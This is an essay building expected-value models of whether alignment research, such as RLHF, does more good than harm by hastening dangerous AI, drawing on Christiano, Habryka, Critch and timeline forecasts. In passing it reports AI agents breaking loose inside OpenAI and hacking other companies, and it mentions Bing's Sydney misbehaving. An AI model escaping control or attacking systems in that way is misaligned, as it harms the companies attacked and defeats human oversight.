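# Is Alignment Research Worth It If It Brings Dangerous AI Sooner? Expected-Value Models of the Trade-off

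## Why alignment research might bring dangerous AI sooner

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, so that powerful systems do not cause catastrophe. Catastrophe here means that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The research includes training methods that get a model to follow instructions, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and theory about how anyone could reliably give a goal to a machine more intelligent than its makers.

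Alignment research aims to make dangerous AI less likely, but it can also make advanced AI arrive sooner, which leaves less time for every other kind of preparation, from further research to law. Whether a given project does more good than harm therefore depends on the size of both effects and on how much a lost year of preparation matters.

### Risks, percentage points and dates

People usually weigh a benefit against a risk by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose a town faces a 4% chance of a flood that would do $300 million of damage, and a levee would reduce the chance to 3%. Expected damage would fall from $12 million to $9 million, so the levee is worth building if it costs less than $3 million, even though nobody knows whether the flood will come.

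The levee lowers the risk from 4% to 3%, a cut of one percentage point, or 25 percent. Confusing the two measures can badly distort a calculation about small changes. Cutting a 20% risk by 0.5 percentage points brings it to 19.5%, but cutting it by 0.5 percent brings it only to 19.9%.

For AI, the catastrophe estimate, p, corresponds to the town's 4%. It is the probability that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, before the project under study has any effect. People in the industry call it P(doom), though not everyone defines it the same way. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction, which leaves out a future where people survive but permanently lose control.

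Current estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after this episode. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Fortune, 2026). *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) gives two other estimates alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really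 badly".

Nate Soares's estimate is much higher. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the organisations most pessimistic about AI, and he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years above 50%, according to Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Business Insider article. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written for the book's anniversary, reviews the year's events, including AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies.

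These positions are hard to compare. Hubinger's figure is for extinction by a set date, while Amodei's covers a vaguer and wider class of bad outcomes. The book's title expresses near certainty, but only if somebody builds superhuman AI. A reader who fully accepts that claim but expects governments to stop the technology in time could consistently hold a fairly low p.

A more basic complaint is that the numbers have no evidence behind them. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk likewise objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific without data to back it. Axios reported that even inside the laboratories, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. These objections seem right as a warning against treating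 p like the town's flood risk, which an engineer could estimate from a century of river records. They are a weaker argument against using p in a decision. Someone choosing whether to start a research project already acts on some view of the danger, and an expected-value model shows what else follows from that view, although it doesn't make the view better founded.

The models need timelines as well as estimates of risk. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, and to shorten timelines is to bring that date closer. Recent forecasts give much earlier dates than before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely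 on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who then expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic now makes AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is accelerating progress 1.7-fold. The most aggressive version of their earlier model had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 at less than 4%. They say they published in a hurry, and their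 separate methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The forecast thus depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any value between 1.3 and 3. Still, if the forecast is even roughly right, half a year could be half or more of the time left before AI takes over AI research.

A superhuman researcher may not be dangerous when it first appears. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that a misaligned one that built its own successors would leave humanity in a very bad position. The date that matters in the models is when dangerous AI arrives, meaning when a system capable of causing a catastrophe is in a position to do so.

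### Three routes from safety work to faster AI

The most direct way alignment research might bring dangerous AI sooner is by making models more useful. A model that ignores instructions is of little use however much it knows, so a method that makes it do what people want also extends what people can do with it. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) gives the example of obedience. An AI that follows its user's intentions can serve as a coding assistant to someone building an unsafe AI. Interpretability can also speed up progress, since developers who understand their models better can improve them faster. Researchers call capability progress that comes as a side effect of safety work a capabilities externality. This side effect matters more now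 than in 2024 because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If METR's estimate is sound, making coding agents more dependable also speeds up the work on their successors.

Alignment research can also bring dangerous AI sooner by making AI companies more money. Customers pay for systems that do as they ask, and companies can spend that revenue, along with the investment it attracts, on more computing power and more researchers. Critch observes that AI companies use advances in controllability almost at once, both to ship products sooner and to build better tools for their own developers. The forum post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023) reproduces a passage in which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that promising products built on language models are how the underlying models will get more funding and more capabilities work. A safety technique can therefore speed up AI development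 without containing any ideas about making AI smarter, as long as it helps make a product that people will buy.

Alignment research can also bring danger sooner without making AI more capable, by making developers more willing to release the systems they have. The AI researcher David Krueger describes this "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it does not do useful things. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy. In between, the incentive to deploy it is large, but nobody understands how it works. Krueger adds that the developer profits from deployment, while everyone bears the risk of extinction. Partial progress on alignment could then be worse than none if it stops at this stage.

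Critch claims that advances in AI safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines". He draws this conclusion from a decade and a half of watching the debate, and he supports it with mechanisms and examples, not measurements. The mechanisms are plausible enough to support the direction of the effect, but they don't establish its size. The claim would hold whether a technique brought AI forward by a few hours or by a year.

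Critch also does not think that a shorter timeline is always a loss. He mentions the "compute overhang" argument, which holds that if AI arrives late, it may be able to abruptly exploit a large surplus of computing hardware, so an earlier and more gradual arrival could be safer. Krueger is unconvinced by the similar argument against pausing AI development. He thinks surplus hardware matters little compared with the jump he expects whenever developers remove people from decision-making, since a machine can decide in milliseconds what an organisation now discusses for weeks. The disagreement matters because hastening AI does harm only if the lost time would have made the world safer.

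### The puzzle of the pessimist

One would expect people who think catastrophe is more likely to be more enthusiastic about alignment research, because they should have more to gain from a complete solution. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95% could gain up to 95 percentage points of safety, while someone who puts it at 20% could gain at most 20.

Yet some of the strongest reservations come from pessimists about AI risk. In 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that it would keep results internal unless it saw a specific reason to release them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* attributes the policy to concern about short timelines and about advancing capabilities, and quotes a later judgement from an insider that the group had been too secretive. Soares has encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work closed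 insofar as it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He does not oppose alignment research in general. When he asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI, he expressly exempted those whose contribution to it was a "mournful negative externality to alignment research". But he does not accept that research is good on balance merely because it advances alignment more than capabilities, and he thinks that most research defended in this way does more harm than good.

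*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues against this attitude. It says that researchers who avoid anything with implications for capabilities will also avoid the promising work, because figuring out how to build an aligned general intelligence involves knowing how to build a general intelligence. It adds that researchers who withhold results cut themselves off from the people building the most advanced systems, who are the ones able to apply those results. The post considers the benefit of such caution minor because it slows AI only slightly. But it doesn't estimate the size of that slowdown, and its conclusion depends on the estimate. A reply beneath the post sensibly points out that costs and benefits differ from case to case, and that withholding an idea can be a clear gain when anyone who builds advanced AI will have to discover it anyway.

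The pessimist's position is not obviously contradictory. A project's benefit is the risk it removes, which can be tiny even when the total risk is enormous. Holding everything else fixed helps show whether the size of p matters on its own.

Suppose a project has a risk reduction, d, of 0.5, meaning that it would lower p by 0.5 percentage points if the arrival date of AI stayed the same. Suppose also that its time removed, t, is half a year, meaning that dangerous AI arrives half a year earlier than it would have without the project. The comparison with the world without the project matters because a technique that another team would have found three months later can remove at most three months. Half a year is far above most published estimates for a single line of research, and the example uses it only to make the mechanism easy to see.

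Two judges assess the project. The pessimist starts from p = 95%, a round figure for the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The moderate starts from p = 20%, the top of Hinton's range. If the date of AI did not move, the project would lower the risk to 94.5% by the pessimist's estimate and to 19.5% by the moderate's. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 5% to 5.5% for the pessimist, a relative increase of 10%, and from 80% to 80.5% for the moderate, a relative increase of about 0.6%. Both judges therefore have to weigh the same gain of half a percentage point against the same lost half-year.

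## The basic calculation: risk removed against time removed

Nobody can weigh percentage points against months without putting a price on the months. The risk price of time, c, is that price: the number of percentage points of catastrophe risk that each lost year adds, because less other preparation gets done. The project takes d points off the risk and the lost time puts c × t points back, so the simplest model needs only one line:

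change in the probability of survival = d − c·t

If only survival, meaning avoiding catastrophe, counts, a project that hastens AI is worth doing when d − c·t is above zero, or equivalently when d/t exceeds c. That is, the project has to remove more risk for each year it brings AI forward than a year of everybody else's preparation would have removed.

The form of the formula above comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In January 2023, in a discussion beneath the forum post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he suggested judging research by "(safety progress) - X * (timelines acceleration)", where X is an exchange rate between the two. He didn't specify units or give a value for X. The formula above uses percentage points of risk for safety progress and years for acceleration, and replaces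 X with c.

The example project has d = 0.5 and t = 0.5, so d/t is 1 point per year. The project breaks even when c is 1 and is worthwhile when c is lower.

| c (points per year) | Cost of the lost half-year | Net change in survival | Pessimist's risk afterwards | Moderate's risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 points | +0.4 points | 94.6% | 19.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 points | 0 | 95% | 20% |
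| 2 | 1 point | −0.5 points | 95.5% | 20.5% |

The formula also gives a break-even point for time. At c = 2, the project would be worth doing only if it made dangerous AI arrive less than three months sooner, while at c = 0.2 the limit would be two and a half years.

The catastrophe estimate, p, sets the two judges' starting points but does not appear in the formula. If a pessimist rejects a project that a moderate supports, they must therefore disagree about at least one of d, t and c, or at least one of them must care about something besides survival.

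### What the inputs compare

Like t, d is a comparison between a world with the project and a world without it. The world without it is harder to picture, because other teams would keep working and may well find the same things.

To estimate d, we ask how much more likely catastrophe would be if the project had never happened but AI arrived on the same date. Suppose a technique would cut the risk by 2 percentage points if it were ready in time, and there is a 75% chance that somebody else would have had it ready anyway. The project then makes a difference only in the remaining 25% of cases, so d is 0.5 percentage points. A project can therefore have a small d even if the technique it produced is very valuable.

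The time removed, t, is the difference between the dates on which dangerous AI arrives with and without the research. Product release dates can be a misleading guide to t. A technique that brings a chatbot to market six months early brings dangerous AI forward by less than six months if dangerous AI also depends on chip factories and power stations, because the earlier chatbot doesn't get those built six months sooner.

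There is dispute over how much to allow for replaceability, the likelihood that other teams would have done the same work. Christiano defended his own field's record in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. A critic in the discussion credited the technique with much of the investment that ChatGPT set off. Christiano replied that replaceability was "a huge correction term". He thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how far. By contrast, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* lists this kind of reasoning among "dangerous" arguments for advancing capabilities, and holds that the downsides are much higher than they may appear.

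The calculation should include replaceability, but this can make projects look harmless individually when they do harm together. Suppose five teams are about to publish the same capability-boosting technique. Each team's t is close to zero, because the other four would publish within weeks. Yet if all five held back, dangerous AI might arrive a year later. The formula evaluates one project given what everyone else does, so the result can favor publishing for each team even when the combined effect is harmful. A funder or professional body that can influence all five should apply the formula to the whole group.

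The calculation also has to allow for other teams in the same way when estimating d and t. The critic of Christiano's post complained that people who played down the effect of RLHF on timelines had also defended the work by saying it would probably not have happened without them. If a rival team would have produced the technique a year later, that reduces the project's d as well as its t. There can be good reasons to treat the two differently, because rivals may be more likely to reproduce some parts of a project than others. A company looking for a product will probably reinvent whatever makes a model pleasant to use, but it has much less reason to reinvent a test for hidden goals. A project that produces both might then have a small t and a large d. But this is a claim about particular rivals, and anyone who relies on it should be able to name them.

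The term c covers everyone else's preparation: other teams' alignment research, security work, laws, treaties, and whatever institutions learn from handling weaker systems. It excludes the project's own results, which d already covers. Its value depends on which months are lost. A commenter on Soares's forum post *A note about differential technological development* asked him to "get quantitative", and thought the time that matters most lies between people grasping the basic shape of a generally intelligent machine and the machine becoming strongly superintelligent. On that view, c is much higher for a month lost from that period than for a month lost before it.

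The formula also allows c to be negative. This could happen over some range if the compute overhang argument is right and a later arrival of AI would be more abrupt and so more dangerous. Hastening AI would then count in a project's favour. The formula applies the same c to every lost month, which is reasonable for a few weeks but doubtful for several years, so when t is large, c should be an average over the whole period.

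### Christiano's rule and the safety-to-capabilities ratio

Christiano offered his rule as an alternative to a ratio. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had urged safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and decision-making. They worried that a researcher can raise a safety score just by building a more intelligent model. Greater intelligence helps a model avoid mistakes but also makes it better at causing harm, so the higher score may leave people no safer.

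Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. They plot how well various image models detect anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. More accurate models generally detect anomalies better, even when nobody was trying to improve detection. A method therefore improves the balance between safety and capabilities if it improves detection while accuracy stays the same, but not if it only moves a model along this trend, as ordinary progress would. They ask researchers to measure both effects and show that safety gains more than it would have by default. For researchers who want to be more cautious, they recommend aiming for no capabilities externality at all.

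A researcher can take both measurements in an afternoon, which no one can do for d or t. But the measurements are benchmark scores, and the link from those scores to catastrophe risk and arrival dates is missing. Christiano pointed out that unreliability keeps many companies from using machine learning, so work that makes practical systems more robust makes AI products more valuable even if it doesn't improve general accuracy. A robustness project could therefore score zero for capabilities on ImageNet and still have a positive t because of the money it brings in.

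His main objection was to ranking projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities. He compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety and 0 units of capabilities with another that yields 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities, where each unit takes similar labour to discover. He considered the first project worse, but it ranks higher by ratio because its ratio is infinite and the second project's is 10. His own rule subtracts X for each unit of capabilities, so the first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X. The second is therefore worth more whenever X is below 9. At X = 2 it is worth 8, eight times as much as the first. At X = 12 it is worth −2, and nobody should do it.

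X = 9 is easier to understand in the units of the basic model. Suppose a unit of safety is 0.05 percentage points of risk and a unit of capabilities is a tenth of a year. The first project then has d = 0.05 and t = 0, and the second has d = 0.5 and t = 0.1. At c = 1, the second project is much better, with a net gain of 0.4 points against 0.05. The two are equal at c = 4.5, which corresponds to X = 9 in these units. Someone who prefers the first project in this example must believe that each lost year adds more than 4.5 points of risk.

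This objection may apply less to Hendrycks and Mazeika than it first appears, because the "safety-capabilities ratio" they want to improve could mean the ratio for the whole field, not for a single project. Suppose the field has accumulated 100 units of safety and 1,000 of capabilities, a ratio of 0.1. A project that adds 1 unit of safety and no capabilities raises the ratio to 0.101, while one that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities raises it to about 0.110. On this reading the second project is better, which is also Christiano's view. He does disagree with their more cautious recommendation to avoid externalities altogether, which rules out the second project whatever X is. The commenter Christiano was answering accepts the ratio as the underlying goal and defends minimal externalities only as the better working policy, because people easily persuade themselves that their own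 work is worth its side effects.

Christiano's comparison also leaves out how much labour the two projects take. If a unit of safety takes about the same labour wherever it comes from, ten harmless projects would need roughly as much labour as the one mixed project and would yield 10 units of safety and 0 of capabilities. That is better than the mixed project's 10 and 1 at any positive X. His argument works if safety progress takes much less labour when researchers stop worrying about side effects. He thinks it does, because he expects the field to make much of its progress by trying to "solve problems that actually exist", and solving such problems tends to make products better. Changing the formula can't settle whether he is right about how research progresses.

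If the units match, comparing d/t with c correctly shows whether a project does more good than harm, but not how much more. A project with d = 1 and t = 1 has the same ratio as one with d = 0.01 and t = 0.01, but at c = 0.5 the larger project raises the chance of survival by 0.5 percentage points and the smaller one by 0.005.

### Where the sum goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to subtract the lost preparation twice. Suppose c is 0.6, so the half-year lost to the example project adds 0.3 points of risk and the project's net value is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points. An adviser asks an expert how much safer the project would make the world, and the expert allows for AI arriving sooner and answers "0.2 points". If the adviser enters 0.2 as d and subtracts c·t again, the result is −0.1, and a worthwhile project looks harmful. The error is hard to spot because both people have reasoned sensibly. To avoid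 it, the adviser has to ask how much safer the project would make the world if AI arrived on the same day with or without it. The opposite mistake is to use the answer to that question without subtracting c·t, which makes every alignment project look beneficial.

A project can help safety more than it helps capabilities and still do harm. Soares rejects the argument that such a project must be good. The two effects can't be compared until they are measured in the same unit, and giving both as percentages hides this problem. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and all preparation together lowers the risk by 1 percentage point per year, of which alignment research contributes 0.4. A project makes alignment research 10% more productive and AI progress 5% faster. Over ten years, the extra alignment research lowers the risk by 0.4 points. But AI now arrives after about nine and a half years,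 and the lost preparation time raises the risk by about 0.48 points. The project leaves the world slightly worse off, even though the percentage gain for alignment is twice that for AI progress. If the project had sped up AI progress by only 2%, the lost time would have raised the risk by about 0.2 points, and the project would have been worthwhile.

Even if the calculation correctly gives a positive result, the project may not be the best use of the people working on it. At c = 0.2 the example project gains 0.4 points. If the same team could spend the same years on something with d = 0.45 and no effect on timelines, it should do that instead. The alternative doesn't have to be alignment research. Persuading governments to delay AI by three months would have t = -0.25, so even with d = 0 it would gain 0.5 points at c = 2, but only 0.05 at c = 0.2. A higher c therefore lowers the value of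 research that hastens AI and makes delay a better alternative for the same people.

Much of the disagreement between Christiano and his opponents is about these alternatives. Hendrycks and Mazeika say many neglected and tractable safety problems require no general progress, whereas general capabilities are "obviously not neglected". If so, a researcher gives up little by avoiding work that also advances capabilities. Christiano thinks the researcher gives up a lot and slows AI down very little. The two sides are closer on research whose first step is to build a more powerful model. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest leaving that step to the rest of the field and studying the results afterwards. Christiano calls the question "complicated" but leans the same way. He would have safety researchers do what works at the current scale and prepare for stronger models as they become available. In the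 basic model, the best alternative to a project is sometimes the same project two years later, when its d may be nearly as large and its t much smaller.

### Half a percentage point in careers

A model from 2023 gives a rough idea of how much work it might take to remove half a percentage point of risk. Its unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so half a point is 5,000 microdooms. The model supposes that a workforce of an ideal size, 100,000 people, would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. It also supposes that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so that each newcomer adds less than the one before. With 350 people already in the field, the next person contributes

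20 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.005 percentage points,

or about 49 microdooms. At that rate the example project's risk reduction equals the work of roughly a hundred careers. Allowing for the diminishing returns that the model itself assumes, the figure is nearer 117.

The answer depends on two assumptions, the 20 points and the 100,000 people. Halving the 20 points would double the number of careers. The moderate has particular reason to doubt the 20-point figure, since subtracting it from a starting risk of 20% implies that a large enough workforce would eliminate the danger.

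Other curves give very different answers. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people removed 10 points of risk in a straight line, each career would avert about 10 microdooms, and removing half a point would take 500 careers. A third version assumes that the existing 350 people have already removed 10 points between them and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The median person then averts 31 microdooms and the average is 286, so removing half a point would take about 160 people at the median rate or 17 at the average.

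The model's workforce figure is also out of date. By 2025 the field had grown to about 1,100 people, some 600 of them in technical research. In the logarithmic version, the next person would avert about 29 microdooms if the field has 600 people and about 16 if it has 1,100. At 16 each, removing half a percentage point of risk would take more than 300 careers. And if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, somebody who starts now may have only a year or two to make the contribution that the model attributes to a whole career.

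The more serious omission here is that the model has no term for time. It treats every career as a gain, but a safety researcher who helps to bring dangerous AI closer has a t as well as a d. Under the formula, a small loss of time cancels contributions of this size. At c = 1, a career that averts 49 microdooms breaks even if it brings dangerous AI forward by just under two days. The break-even point is about nine days at c = 0.2 and less than one day at c = 2. For the newcomer to a field of 1,100 people, it is about 14 hours at c = 1.

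## How much time does alignment research remove?

Nobody can observe when dangerous AI would have arrived without a particular piece of research, so published estimates of t are inferred, mostly from head counts and money. They range from a few days, which one researcher estimated for his own work over four years, to about four months for the release of ChatGPT.

### What a tenth of the researchers can do

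In the January 2023 discussion where he proposed his linear rule, Christiano guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety, without worrying about whether their work also advanced capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers should add less than that because they aren't trying to make AI more capable.

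How many weeks this amounts to depends on how far away dangerous AI is. A 1% speed-up brings dangerous AI forward by about five weeks on a ten-year timeline and about one week on a two-year timeline. A 3% speed-up brings it forward by about three and a half months on the longer timeline and three weeks on the shorter one. Removing half a year, as the example project does, would take a speed-up of about 5% sustained for ten years or 33% sustained for two. If Lifland and colleagues are right about how little time is left, hardly any single line of research could still have a t of half a year.

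Five weeks divided equally among the 1,100 people in the field in 2025 is about 47 minutes each, far less than the 14 hours at which a newcomer's career breaks even when c = 1. But an equal share is a poor guide to any particular project, because the five weeks could come almost entirely from one or two techniques.

Christiano refined the estimate later in 2023, in the discussion beneath *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He guessed that a safety researcher who ignores side effects speeds up AI one tenth as much as someone who works on capabilities directly. He thought many people in the safety community would say the two were about equal, or even that good alignment work speeds up AI ten times as much. If safety researchers make up 10% of the total, combining each answer with his 3% figure shows how much the estimate depends on this ratio.

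| Effect of one safety researcher, relative to one capabilities researcher | Speed-up from the whole field | Time removed from ten years | Time removed from two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3% | 11 days | 2 days |
| Equal | 3% | 3.5 months | 3 weeks |
| Ten times | 24% | 1.9 years | 4.6 months |

The last row extrapolates from a guess about 10% more researchers to a doubling of the workforce, so it is only a rough indication. It also implies that a tenth of the researchers unintentionally speed up AI about as much as everyone else combined. That is hard to believe of the field as a whole, but it could be true of an unusual project.

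Christiano also guessed how much harm acceleration does, and from this estimated that side effects cancel 1–10% of the value of safety work. His best estimate was near 1%, because he thinks capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings AI closer. Better chips, experience with products and newly trained people also contribute. This reason for a low estimate seems weaker when a technique helps sell products, because the revenue also pays for chips and engineers.

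Head counts can also mislead if a few people supply ideas that everyone else builds on. A commenter in the January discussion thought that people worried about AI safety were unusually good at picturing general AI, and gave Christiano's work on human feedback as the prime example. Christiano replied that clever ideas mostly don't drive progress, and that the field had persistently spent too little on making models larger. To the extent that safety people had sped AI up, he thought they had done it by correcting this mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3. But he counted that as a deliberate push for capabilities, which a head count of safety researchers doesn't measure.

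### Human feedback and ChatGPT

People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text, but this alone doesn't make it follow instructions. Developers can then train it to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, people also rate or compare the model's own answers, and a second model learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF can teach a model things that people can recognise but couldn't easily demonstrate.

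Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, hoping it would lead to ways of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. That month Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his part in RLHF and early language models had made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He has an interest in the answer, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

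His main argument is that RLHF made little difference to what AI products could do. He thinks that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that developers have other ways to fix obvious faults. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded for other reasons: OpenAI trained it to talk directly with ordinary users, made it easy for anyone to try, and released it before the public had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He believes that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused much the same sensation, and that the public would have noticed the progress by the time GPT-4 came out anyway.

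Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this in the comments. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought imitation would have been a poor substitute, especially for keeping a chatbot away from controversial remarks, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

Comparisons between actual models are inconclusive. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which an OpenAI model that used RLHF was only modestly better than its predecessor, which imitated the answers people rated highest. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) cites evidence of a larger effect. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, an RLHF-trained forerunner of ChatGPT, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. According to Ngo, the larger model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which would mean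 that RLHF achieved far more than imitation. But Beth Barnes of METR cautioned him that the result probably reflects the fact that InstructGPT was trained to please OpenAI's own raters.

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, misbehaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its failure as evidence that a company needs RLHF to make a product it can sell. One commenter in the thread blamed poor training instead, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Another suspected that RLHF improves good answers modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones. That would reconcile most of the evidence, and it somewhat favours Habryka's view, because companies often decide whether to release a chatbot based on its worst answers.

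Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this unreasonable because he was using a narrower definition of AI investment. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion a year, including what large technology companies spend internally. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of that total, and Christiano said he could probably agree with that estimate. He guessed that a rise of this size would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks.

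Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought each dollar ChatGPT attracted would shorten timelines three to five times as much as the average dollar of AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka's estimate is higher because it also includes other considerations, such as a small chance that ChatGPT changed the race far more drastically.

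Both estimates depend on Habryka's investment totals. Another commenter thought these were much too high and guessed that the large companies would spend only about $50 billion between them in 2023. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups would bring the total to $150 billion. In that case $10 billion would be nearly 7% of the total, and Christiano's method would give an estimate of more than two weeks.

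The gap between the two men's estimates of t matters a good deal in the basic formula, because each estimate gives a different break-even value of c for a project with the example's risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points.

| Source of the estimate | Time removed | Break-even c (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on his own work from 2017 to 2020 | about 4 days | 46 |
| Christiano, on the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 26 to 6.5 |
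| Habryka, on the ChatGPT release | 8–16 weeks | 3.3 to 1.6 |
| The example project | 26 weeks | 1 |

On Christiano's figures, a project that removed 0.5 points of risk and had as large an effect on timelines as ChatGPT would be worth doing unless each lost year added at least 6.5 points of risk. On Habryka's figures, the same project could be harmful if each lost year added only 2 or 3 points.

These figures describe the release of a product, and the t of the research behind it could be smaller. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's view that imitation would have worked nearly as well implies a share close to zero. The effect also depends on what the company does with the research. According to Christiano, Anthropic trained a very similar assistant long before ChatGPT came out and used it for research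 without attracting attention, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. He concludes that critics should object to laboratories generating hype to their own advantage, not to the safety research that makes products viable. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the release still counts toward t. If researchers can foresee that their employer will turn a technique into a product, the product is part of the difference between the world with their project and the world without it.

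### Who else would have done it

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without Christiano. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and would probably have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. He wanted to see a team with no connection to Christiano arrive at the same method. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

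Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a history of DeepMind that supports Habryka. Geoffrey Irving led the early work on RLHF for language models at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said that he had expected the method to fail because using only reinforcement learning "seemed too easy". DeepMind, the most obvious rival, therefore got the method from the same small circle of safety researchers. That and Hassabis's doubts make it less likely that a purely commercial team was only months behind, although the commercial incentive to find something like RLHF was growing as language models improved.

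Ngo draws the harsher conclusion that if OpenAI's safety researchers had held back, the people most likely to do the work were other safety researchers, who were telling themselves that someone else would do it anyway. This is a real-world example of the five-team problem, in which each team's t is small but their combined effect is not.

Quick rivals reduce both d and t, so one commenter argued that if RLHF was bound to come anyway, Christiano's work must have made no difference either way. Christiano replied that doing things sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He argues that the balance was favourable because OpenAI's safety team developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, which gave alignment researchers years to learn from it while it brought in little money. If so, the same head start could mean a small t and a larger d.

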